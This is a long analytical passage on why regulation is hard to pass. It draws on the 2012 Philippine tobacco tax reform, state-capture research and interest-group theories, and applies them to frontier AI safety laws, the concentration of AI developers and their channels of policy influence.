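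The development writer Duncan Green objected in *What does the evidence tell us about 'thinking and working politically'* (Green, 2019) that much relevant work does not carry the "thinking and working politically" label and so never entered the sample. He also questioned what would count as evidence, since a reform happens once, under circumstances that include chance and personality. He thought that researchers working alongside a programme were probably best placed to explain a reform. Niheer Dasandi replied that authors could at least compare a programme with similar ones in the same country that had ignored politics and failed, or check insiders' accounts against statistics, press coverage and interviews with other participants. Most of the 44 studies did not meet even these modest requests.

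In the same exchange, Marquette also raised the concern that many case studies recommend hiring well-connected local staff, but hardly anyone has examined what happens when aid programmes routinely let political insiders direct money. She regards such programmes as experiments without the usual safeguards.

Green's example of better evidence was research on reform campaigns in the Philippines by John Sidel, a political scientist at the London School of Economics. Green called him independent, which is only partly right. Sidel (2014) states in *Achieving Reforms in Oligarchical Democracies* that he did the research in connection with Coalitions for Change, a joint programme of the Australian government and the Asia Foundation, and that both helped him arrange interviews and obtain documents. His account of the 2012 tax on cigarettes and alcohol is still unusually useful, because readers can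 check much of it against public votes, tax rates and revenue figures.

### The Philippine tobacco and alcohol tax

Before 2012 the Philippines taxed cigarettes in four price tiers. The tax was 2.72 pesos a pack on the cheapest brands and 12 pesos on premium brands, according to Economics for Health's *New Bill in the Philippines Passed to Increase Tobacco Taxes*. The government classified brands by their 1997 prices and did not adjust the rates for inflation, so the tax lost value every year. Total tax revenue fell from 17% of national income in 1997 to 12.8% in 2009. Sidel, drawing on World Bank figures, attributes two-thirds of the decline to excise taxes of this kind.

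Philip Morris Fortune Tobacco Corporation, formed by a merger of the country's two largest cigarette makers, had the most to lose. The Asia Foundation puts the two makers' combined market share in 2010 at 90%, and Sidel puts the merged company's share at more than 90%. WHO's *Tobacco Control in the Philippines* (2023) accuses Philip Morris of using its power to manipulate legislation and of protecting its interests through lawsuits. It also estimates that tobacco killed 87,600 people a year in a country where 28% of adults smoked. The reformers faced a second near-monopoly in the San Miguel brewery, which sold about 95% of the country's beer.

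Earlier attempts to raise the tax had failed, including one in the 1990s that President Fidel Ramos and his allies in Congress supposedly supported strongly. *Will tobacco lobby snatch victory from jaws of defeat?*, an opinion column in the Inquirer, counted two wins for the tobacco lobby before 2012. One veteran of the tax campaigns told Sidel that the earlier ones had never tied the tax to health. In the meantime, anti-smoking groups had won a tobacco regulation law in 2003 and persuaded the government to join the international tobacco control treaty in 2005. Politicians now found it harder to treat cigarettes as an ordinary product.

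Benigno Aquino, who became president in 2010, had promised during his campaign not to introduce new taxes or raise existing rates. The push for reform came largely from Action for Economic Reforms, a small advocacy group whose members had known some of his senior officials for years. The group supplied figures, presentations and drafting help, and argued for repairing an existing tax. Aquino made the bill a priority in August 2011.

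The proposal attracted allies because it gave each of them something different. Kim Henares, who ran the tax bureau, was trying to increase revenue. Health Secretary Ona wanted to extend public health insurance but had to pay for it from existing revenue sources, according to Harvard Ministerial Leadership Program's *Expanding Health Insurance Coverage in the Philippines* (2024). A tobacco control alliance saw that a new administration would probably review many policies, so it asked to meet Ona and proposed paying for the insurance with higher taxes on cigarettes and alcohol. Doctors' associations, academic economists, youth groups and some farmers also joined. Melbourne Asia Review's *How civil society in the Philippines helped pass the 'Sin Tax' law* notes that the campaigners presented the bill as a health reform rather than a way of raising money.

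They also accepted help from the tobacco industry. British American Tobacco wanted to sell more cigarettes in the Philippines, but the tiered tax made it hard for its products to compete, so it openly supported a single rate. Sidel compares this to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who both wanted American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally.

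The reformers had to make a concession on beer because San Miguel's chairman, Eduardo Cojuangco, had founded a political party with many members in Congress. They agreed early on to limit the tax increases for beer and spirits, and the party's members then voted for much higher taxes on cigarettes. In the Inquirer's *Debate on ‘sin’ tax expected to heat up in Senate*, a Philip Morris representative complained that under the House version the tax on tobacco would rise by 700% in the first two years and the tax on beer by 32%.

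The president had strong leverage over legislators because he controlled the release of money for their districts. He pushed the bill in the year before the 2013 elections, when they needed that money most. The chairs of the tax committees in both chambers were close to the cigarette company, according to Sidel, and both had to resign while the bill was in Congress.

The Senate chair, Ralph Recto, proposed a weaker bill in October 2012. Action for Economic Reforms had obtained a Philip Morris position paper and publicised evidence that Recto had based his proposal on it. Newspapers adopted the group's nickname for the bill, the "Recto Morris Bill". Several prominent doctors visited Recto to demand his resignation, and he gave up the chair later that day. He also had an ordinary constituency interest, since the company's headquarters and main factory were in his home province.

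The amount of money at stake changed at each step. The figures below come from the Inquirer's report, the Philippine news site Rappler, and GMA News' *One vote makes all the difference as Senate ratifies controversial sin tax*.

| Version | Extra revenue expected in the first year | Share from tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Government's target | 60 billion pesos | 50% |
| House | about 32 billion pesos | about 85% |
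| Senate | 39.5 billion pesos | 60% |
| Final law | 34 billion pesos | 69% |

The Senate passed its own version by 15 votes to 2 on 20 November. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on a compromise, which the Senate approved on 11 December by only 10 votes to 9, with four senators absent. The Senate president and the majority leader both voted against it. The objectors gave conflicting reasons, so the narrow margin does not simply reflect the tobacco company's influence. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that the bill would destroy the tobacco industry, while Joker Arroyo asked why the negotiators had given up the Senate's higher revenue target. Recto complained that the compromise removed money for workers who lost their jobs.

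The final law was expected to raise about $850 million in its first year, little more than half of what the government had wanted. But its structure was strong. It would tax all cigarettes at 30 pesos a pack by 2017, about eleven times the old rate on the cheapest brands, and the rate would then rise by 4% a year without another vote. Most of the new money would go to health care. The finance department and the tax bureau said they were happy with it.

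Excise revenue in the first half of 2013 was 46% higher than a year earlier. According to Economics for Health, cigarette sales fell by 32.5% in the first two years, and smoking declined substantially from its 2009 level of 28.3%. The 2009 figure predates the law by more than three years, so earlier campaigns may have caused some of that decline. Sales figures may also miss smuggled cigarettes, a problem the Senate president raised in the debate. Even so, such a large fall in sales is hard to explain without the tax.

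### What the Philippine case can prove

Sidel rejects the idea that Aquino's support alone explains the law. Ramos had supported a similar reform and failed, Aquino did not take office intending to raise the tax, and the bill survived by one vote, so it needed all the support it had. This argument is reasonable, and most of the 44 case studies lack a comparison like the one with Ramos. But the two attempts differed in many ways besides the coalition. By 2012 the public was better informed about smoking, the government was looking for money to pay for health insurance, and British American Tobacco had a reason to support the bill.

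The case is weaker evidence for the aid agencies' methods. Coalitions for Change began in April 2012, eight months after Aquino made the bill a priority. The activists had fought the tobacco companies since the 1990s and knew the committees, the officials and the tax code in detail. Sidel concluded that experienced local activists may need very little costly guidance from donors. The activists did analyse who would support and who would block the bill, but most of what they knew came from experience. No one can say how much a commissioned stakeholder study would have added.

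Sidel later compared the programme's campaigns on tax, land, education, elections and disaster planning in *Thinking and Working Politically in Development* (Sidel and Faustino 2019). His co-author, Jaime Faustino, was one of the people he had interviewed for the earlier study. According to LSE's *Promoting policy reforms in the Philippines*, the programme achieved more reforms than traditional aid projects did, but was far less effective when it merely supported an agenda that the government had already set. This is the sort of comparison Dasandi asked for, but the summary comes from Sidel's own university, and no outside evaluator has confirmed it yet.

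### What firms gain by capturing a state

The Philippine reformers accused one company of holding too much power over Congress. A survey of firms in former communist countries shows more broadly what companies gain from such power and how it harms everyone else. Joel Hellman and Daniel Kaufmann, then at the World Bank, developed the idea of state capture to describe firms that shape the laws themselves to their advantage. State capture is broader than regulatory capture, which usually refers to a single agency, because it can include buying votes in parliament, presidential decrees or court rulings.

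Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* reports that the survey took place in late 1999 and covered 22 countries, usually with 125 to 150 firms in each. Researchers identified firms that took part in capture by asking managers about payments to officials to influence new laws and rules. They measured how far capture had spread in each country by asking how much the sale of laws, decrees and court decisions affected the manager's own business.

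*Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2003) distinguishes capture, where firms pay officials to change the rules, from influence, where firms shape the rules without paying, and administrative corruption, where firms bribe officials over how they apply existing rules. The firms with influence were mostly large, old ones that had inherited ties to the state. Those that engaged in capture were mostly large newcomers competing against them.

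In countries where capture was common, the firms that practised it had better protection for their property and performed better than other firms. This harmed the rest of the economy, and firms in those countries performed worse overall. In countries where capture was rare, paying for favourable rules brought no such advantage. Petty bribery brought firms no specific benefit anywhere.

These are associations from a single survey. Successful firms may simply have had more money to spend on officials, and managers may not have answered questions about bribery honestly. But the finding that capture benefits firms only where it is widespread suggests that reformers may achieve more by making laws harder to buy than by pursuing one company. In the original World Bank version of the paper, Hellman and colleagues recommended transparency, political accountability, more competition and a stronger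 voice for the rest of society. They considered the task hardest where capture had already produced monopolies with powerful political backers. The Philippine campaigners used several of these remedies in a country with such a monopoly. They publicised a company's private position paper, brought doctors into the hearings and worked with a rival manufacturer.

The survey focused on illicit payments, so it is of limited use for understanding countries where companies can legally donate and lobby. Kaufmann wrote in a retrospective 25 years later for R4D, a development organisation, that capture can be entirely legal, because those who control the rules can legalise what they do. He added that scholars now count political leaders and parties among the possible captors.

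### Lessons for AI, and their limits

The clearest lesson for AI is to look for a company that stands to gain from the rule, as British American Tobacco did from a single tax rate. A developer that already pays for audits is the obvious candidate. The Philippine reformers also had to win over the brewers by taxing beer leniently. That kind of bargain suits a tax, because the leniency cost the government some revenue without making the cigarette tax any less effective. But an AI rule that exempted one large developer to win its support might leave the most dangerous model unregulated.

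Reformers can also look for a powerful ministry with its own reason to want the rule. The finance department supported the tobacco tax because it raised money. An audit requirement doesn't raise money, so a security ministry is a more likely ally for AI safety groups. It may worry that a foreign government will steal model weights or that models will help people make biological weapons. But it may also want the most capable models for its own use as soon as possible, in which case it could support strict security rules while opposing anything that delays development.

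The Philippine campaign also shows why it helps to prepare early and act when attention is high. The tobacco control alliance approached the health secretary when a change of government had opened many policies to review, and the president acted when legislators were thinking about re-election. Action for Economic Reforms already had its figures and contacts. An AI safety group that started drafting its bill only after a serious accident would probably be too late.

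Other advantages would be hard to reproduce. By 2012 no serious participant could deny that smoking kills, and doctors could testify about patients they had treated. AI has caused incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but the worst harms that safety rules address have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. A company opposing an AI rule can therefore find credible experts who share its view, which a cigarette maker could no longer do.

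Cigarettes were also easy to tax. Officials could count packs, collect the money cheaply from a few producers and spend it on health insurance. Within six months the government could show higher revenue, and Aquino's candidates did well in the 2013 elections. A successful AI audit, by contrast, prevents an accident. Voters are unlikely to notice, and the legislators who supported the audit cannot prove that they prevented anything.

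Aid agencies also had the advantage of being able to offer or withhold money. A Dutch workshop on Kenya's politics contributed to a decision to resume direct aid to the Kenyan government, and DFID used its own study to decide which reforms to fund. An AI safety group has no comparable leverage over the US Congress. This may matter less than it appears, since DFID doubted it could do much about Kenyan patronage even with its budget. In the Philippines, the decisive pressure came from a president who controlled money that legislators wanted for their districts. Supporters of an AI audit bill would need someone in a similar position, such as a party leader who can offer wavering members votes on their own bills.

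## Why is a rule easier to block than to pass?

The audit rule needs an ally with that kind of leverage because it has to survive all five stages, from the agenda to enforcement, while an opponent has to stop it at only one. If the rule had a 70% chance of surviving each stage, independently of the others, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving all five. Every new law faces this disadvantage. Economists and political scientists have found other disadvantages that depend on who pays for the rule, what law already exists and how well people can predict the rule's effects.

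### Four firms against 100 million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of four AI developers $100 million and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. It would cost $400 million in total and bring benefits of $1 billion, so it is worth adopting. But a developer with $100 million at stake will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for it to gain $10.

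The small stake is only part of the explanation. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will usually not work for a common goal even if they all agree on it. Everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Suppose that $5 million of campaigning changes the probability of adoption by ten percentage points. A developer that spends this sum against the rule saves an expected $10 million, so it gains by fighting even if the other three do nothing. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has enough at stake to act alone. At the same rate, a supporter who donates $10 raises the probability by 0.00002 percentage points, which is worth 0.0002 cents to her.

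Olson thought this explained why American businesses were much better organised than consumers, workers or farmers. Most industries contained only a few firms, and he cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups could organise only if they compelled people to join or gave members something that outsiders couldn't have. Farmers joined the Farm Bureau, for example, partly because members got help first from the county's agricultural adviser, and the bureau's lobbying was a by-product. An AI safety group has little to offer its members alone, because a safer model also protects people who never joined.

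Olson recognised several limits to his theory. He thought an industry was strongest on questions that concerned it alone and weaker on questions that divided the nation, where it faced other organised groups. The four developers would therefore have more influence over a technical definition in the audit bill than over a public argument about whether AI could kill people.

Olson also conceded that his theory explained little about philanthropic lobbies, which many AI safety groups are. A donor who thinks advanced AI endangers everyone sees far more at stake than a $10 benefit. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson wrote that if people expect an infinite benefit, even a tiny increase in its probability can justify a contribution. He doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, but the same reasoning would apply to someone who expects a rule to prevent human extinction.

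### Rules that an industry wants

An organised industry can ask for rules as well as oppose them. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. Firms often prefer protection from new competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it. Politicians supply the protection because they need votes and funds. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters she protects would have lost too little from each favour to notice.

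Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train. Preventing road damage could justify a weight limit but not this difference, because a truck damages a road equally in either case.

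Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker, and over half of his statistical estimates were not significant. But vets, whose customers include well-organised livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population. This fits his claim that an organised opponent can delay or prevent a law.

Stigler's article became closely associated with regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a less absolute view, pointing out that a rule can benefit the public and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Tests of new drugs may protect patients, for example, but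 an established manufacturer can afford them more easily than a small innovator.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the work of Olson and Stigler to AI and concludes that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would mostly leave AI to long-standing general law, such as the right to sue for harm. But companies organised well enough to shape a statute may also be able to prevent one, so the absence of a new law can also be evidence of their influence.

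### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Stigler's theory works best when regulation benefits the industry at the public's expense. The political scientist James Q. Wilson treated this as one of four possibilities, depending on whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many receive the benefits.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
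| **Many people pay** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A tariff that protects one industry is an example of client politics, since a few firms gain and millions of shoppers pay slightly more. A labour law that sets employers against unions is an example of interest-group politics, with an organised lobby on each side. A state pension scheme is majoritarian, because nearly everyone pays and expects to benefit.

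Most frontier safety rules are a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay to protect a large public. Wilson thought such rules could pass if someone took up the cause of unorganised people, usually with the help of a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. He published a book on dangerous cars in 1965. After General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, the company's president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed a car safety law the same year as the apology.

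The content of an AI rule can change which category of politics it falls into. A licence that only the largest developers could obtain would resemble client politics, whatever its supporters intended. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay about the California bill SB 1047, describes a route to interest-group politics. In its hypothetical example, an agency created to prevent AI catastrophes finds few to prevent. Meanwhile, parents begin to replace public schools with AI tutors. Teachers' unions press legislators to act, and the agency, anxious to prove its worth, uses its power over the underlying models to help the unions. Lawyers and doctors could have similar reasons to want a regulator, so safety groups may not be the only ones asking for rules.

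### Why an existing law can block a better one

A campaigner who knows that four developers will fight a rule still can't tell whether the governor will sign it. In the invented state described earlier, the forecast for the audit law was 48.6 on the scale of strictness and the governor's ideal was 40. In Tsebelis's theory of veto players, a veto player also compares the bill with the law already in force, which will remain if the bill fails. The simplest version assumes that she prefers whichever is closer to her ideal.

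If the existing law stands at 10, it is 30 points from what the governor wants. She will accept anything from 10 to 70, so she signs the bill at 48.6 even though she finds it too strict. If the state had instead passed a modest law a few years ago that stands at 35, the existing law would be only 5 points from her ideal, and she would accept only bills from 35 to 45. She would then veto the same bill, which is 8.6 points from her ideal, even though her opinions hadn't changed.

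The modest law also weakens the sponsor's bargaining position. With almost no law in place, a sponsor who controlled the wording could propose 69 and expect the governor to sign, because the governor would slightly prefer it to 10. After the modest law, the most the sponsor could get is 45.

A second veto player can prevent change altogether. The legislative leader in the same example wants 60. If the law stands at 50, the governor will accept only 30 to 50 and the leader only 50 to 70, so nothing can replace it. Nor can anything replace an existing law elsewhere between 40 and 60. Adding a committee chair with an ideal of 50 would make no difference, since she would accept any change that the governor and the leader both preferred. But if the chair wanted 20, no law between 20 and 60 could be replaced. The number of veto players therefore matters less than the distance between the most extreme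 of them.

Safety groups that reject modest laws to hold out for a strong one take a risk, because the state has little protection while they wait and the strong bill may never come. They also assume that the governor's ideal policy is fixed. A law that made developers report incidents could reveal failures that persuade her to want stricter rules, and a developer that had already hired compliance staff might object less to the next duty. If neither happens, however, the modest law will have removed the best argument for a stronger one, that something is better than nothing.

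### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

A reform can fail even when most of the people voting on it would benefit. Suppose that of 100 voters, 60 would gain 1 unit of income and 40 would lose 1. If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose only 40 of the winners can tell that they will gain. The remaining 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each therefore expects to lose a third of a unit:

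(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) ÷ 60 = −1/3

All 60 vote no, so the reform fails 60 to 40. If someone imposed it anyway, 60 people would end up better off and vote to keep it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this kind of uncertainty creates a bias towards the status quo even when voters are rational and don't mind taking risks.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that harms most of them, but they can repeal it once they discover the mistake. When they wrongly reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. The winners could promise to compensate the losers, and in this example they would gain enough to do so. But once the reform had revealed who gained, the winners would be the majority and could vote to break their promise.

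A comment on the article, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives another reason why an adopted reform may survive. People move into the activities that the reform rewards and then vote to protect it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand. An AI audit law might create a profession of auditors whose livelihoods depend on keeping it.

AI start-ups resemble the 60 uncertain voters. A start-up may support rules for large companies but still worry that it will become one, or that regulators will later extend the rules to smaller firms. A high threshold for training computation can reduce opposition because most companies can see that they won't have to comply. They can be less sure of this if the law lets an agency lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering it may therefore help reduce opposition.

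### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some firms expect to gain from regulation and argue for it on public safety grounds. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle named the alliance between such firms and public-interest advocates after the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers have money to help those who do.

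Suppose a yearly safety audit costs $20 million regardless of a developer's size. This is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If the smaller company closes and its customers bring the larger one an extra $50 million in annual profit, the larger company is $30 million better off each year after paying for the audit. It has a reason to support the audit even if its managers think the audit won't prevent any harm.

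The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to public regulation, thinks AI is especially prone to such alliances. It argues that five or six companies have traded the lead in AI, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Leading developers therefore have a motive to burden their rivals. They also know far more about their models than legislators do, and the entrepreneurs whom a rule would keep out of the market cannot lobby because they have not yet founded their companies.

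The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but it shows only that developers have a motive and gives no example of an AI safety rule that one of them obtained in this way. The details of a rule are a better test. A company that wanted to harm small competitors would prefer a flat duty on every developer, but the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit exempts smaller ones. Such a rule could still help one large developer against another. Even if a company supports a rule out of self-interest, safety advocates may be right about it, because the company's motive doesn't determine whether an audit finds dangerous flaws.

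### Rules for developers and rules for their customers

A developer's attitude to a safety rule may also depend on whether the rule binds its business partners. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm, such as a healthcare provider or law firm, adapts it for a particular use.

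The government moves first by announcing a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in the system's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. They then sell the product and divide the revenue. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest numerical case, revenue equals final safety plus final performance, each firm receives half, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the work it does:

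payoff = ½ × (final safety + final performance) − (own safety work)² − (own performance work)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety and 0.25 to performance, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5. The formula gives the following results under different rules, with the same performance in every row.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
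|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist reduces safety, even though the product already exceeds it. If the developer kept adding 0.25, its safety work would earn it 0.25 in revenue and cost 0.0625, for a net gain of 0.1875. If it does no safety work, the specialist must reach 0.4 alone, and the developer receives 0.2 at no cost. The developer therefore stops, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A minimum of 0.6 avoids this fall because the specialist must go beyond the old level, but the developer still leaves all the work to the specialist.

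Both firms do better than in an unregulated market when the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1.0 from the specialist. Without the law, each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue, so both do too little. They could agree to do more, but unless regulation makes the agreement binding, the specialist, which moves last, would profit from breaking it. The developer knows this, so it breaks the agreement first.

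The table also suggests why companies might lobby against a joint rule that helps them both. The developer earns more if the law instead sets a minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone, and the specialist earns most when the law binds only the developer. In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues noted that rules for specialists alone often let the developer take advantage of them. A frontier developer that argues for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models may sincerely believe in that approach, but may also profit from it. Both firms will favor the joint rule only if neither expects to get a rule that binds just the other.

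These results don't depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for specialists lowers safety whenever costs have this squared form and both firms would invest in safety and performance without the rule. The proof that both firms can gain also requires that safety work and performance work don't make each other too much cheaper. In 49,686 simulated games, weak rules still sometimes lowered safety when the firms negotiated their shares of the revenue, under each of three methods of bargaining.

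The model leaves out much of what makes frontier AI hard to regulate. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. It has only one developer, so no rival can gain by neglecting safety. It also takes the government's minimum safety standard as given and assumes strict enforcement, so nobody lobbies or cheats. The results are more persuasive about everyday product safety, such as the accuracy of a medical chatbot, than about an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

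### Why safety laws pass anyway

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Both became law even though these theories seem to predict that frontier safety laws will almost never pass.

Veto-player theory explains these laws most easily. Where there was little law, even cautious officials could prefer a new rule to the status quo, as the governor did when the law stood at 10. The theory predicts that supporters will have difficulty later, when they try to turn disclosure into mandatory audits or licences.

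The content of the laws matters most for Stigler's theory. If large developers already publish safety frameworks, a duty to publish one adds little to their burden and may embarrass a competitor that doesn't. But the theory is hard to refute on this point, because its defenders can say that the industry acquired a mild law and that a harsh law is one of the exceptions Stigler allowed for. A fair test would have to establish, before the vote, which companies expected to gain and whether they supported the bill.

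Olson's calculation depends on the four developers having the same interest. If one of them already pays for such audits, it has a reason to support the rule rather than help the others block it. Wealthy donors can also pay for a campaign that ordinary beneficiaries would never fund, as some did for stricter AI rules in the 2026 elections.

Crises can change what officials want. In the invented state, the governor vetoed a bill at 48.6 because she wanted 40 and the existing law, at 35, was closer. If a serious accident moved her ideal to 60, she would accept anything from 35 to 85 and sign the same bill. Veto-player theory can describe the effect of that shift but cannot predict when it will happen.

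The theories also underestimate persuasion, as one of Stigler's own examples later showed. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, which suited the existing ones. Most of them opposed deregulation at first, and each passenger had only a little to gain from it. But economists had argued for years that the board's rules kept fares high. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the argument in hearings in 1975, and President Carter later appointed one of those economists, Alfred Kahn, to chair the board. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, seven years after Stigler's article. High inflation helped by making cheaper fares popular with politicians of both parties. It also helped that economists of the left and right largely agreed, which AI experts do not yet do about catastrophic risk.

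## How does having only a few leading AI firms affect who writes the rules?

The established American airlines were a small group with a lot to lose from deregulation, but they failed to prevent it. Frontier AI developers are also a small group, but governments need them in more ways than they needed the airlines. These developers bring investment, sell systems that governments use, and know more than any regulator about the models a safety rule would cover.

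### How few firms there are

The thresholds in AI laws show how few companies legislators have in mind. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit has a $1 billion spending threshold. California's 2025 law reserves its strictest duties for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and take in more than $500 million a year. Such laws could apply to perhaps a dozen firms, based on the R Street Institute's count of leaders and close followers. The chip market is even more concentrated. Nvidia sells most of the specialised processors that AI companies buy, although Google designs its own.

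Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explained why the number of leading AI firms stays small. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little. A $1 billion training run costs $1,000 per customer for a company with a million customers and $10 for one with 100 million. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce, and the first company to market has an advantage. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

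In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear leader. Several companies have overtaken one another since then, so the field remains a small group of rivals so far, an outcome Vipra and Korinek had allowed for. But investments link some of these rivals. In 2023 Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also had a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Inflection AI. Nvidia had invested in Inflection AI and Cohere, both potential buyers of its chips.

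### From concentration to influence

A few firms can organise more easily than many, as Olson argued. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information. Competitors that exchange such information directly risk an antitrust investigation, so having the Forum as an intermediary may well improve safety. The Forum also gives a few companies a place to agree on what counts as good practice before a legislature has considered the question.

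Developers also have structural power, which is influence they have even without lobbying, because governments depend on them. When California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on severe AI risks, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to him that they were "very concerned" about its effect on the state's "innovation economy". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, quotes their letter. The governor vetoed the bill. Developers had also lobbied against it, so nobody can say how much of the pressure came from their campaign and how much from fear of losing the industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in Germany have discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies.

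Governments also depend on these firms' products, but being customers gives them power over the firms. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 26 March a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The wider debate was about whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons and what rules should govern their use in intelligence work. A department with hundreds of interchangeable suppliers would have had little reason to fight one of them over its terms. The dispute also suggests that a government can put heavy pressure on a single supplier and that a court can restrain it.

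Regulators need companies' knowledge because nobody else has trained a frontier model. The AI Now Institute complains that industry players such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped set many of the safety validation standards at the American and British AI safety institutes. The American institute's public agreement with Anthropic covered research, testing and evaluation. That shows close cooperation, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the standards. The institute needed some cooperation because it would have had little to test without access to the models.

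A company can also threaten to leave a market. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Meta went further in July 2024, announcing that it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there.

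Concentration makes such threats more serious. If one of five frontier developers left Europe, businesses there would have at most four alternatives, and those four could raise their prices, whereas customers of one accounting-software company among a thousand would just switch to another. But the departing developer would also lose its European revenue to its competitors, which may be why Altman's threat lasted two days. Withholding a single product costs a company much less, so legislators have more reason to believe it will.

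### Which channels companies use

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers, advocates and grantmakers. Four were with European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, asked which mattered most in AI policy, and invited them to add others.

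Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A company that persuades a legislator to correct a badly drafted clause has influenced the law without capturing it. A bad law that officials would have adopted without industry pressure isn't capture either, even if the industry likes it.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
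|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, testify and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote helpful research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
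| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of official bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Experts described companies setting the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that open-source models are too important to the economy to restrict. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for legislation. One expert complained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they can produce more statistics than anyone else and civil society groups struggle to take part.

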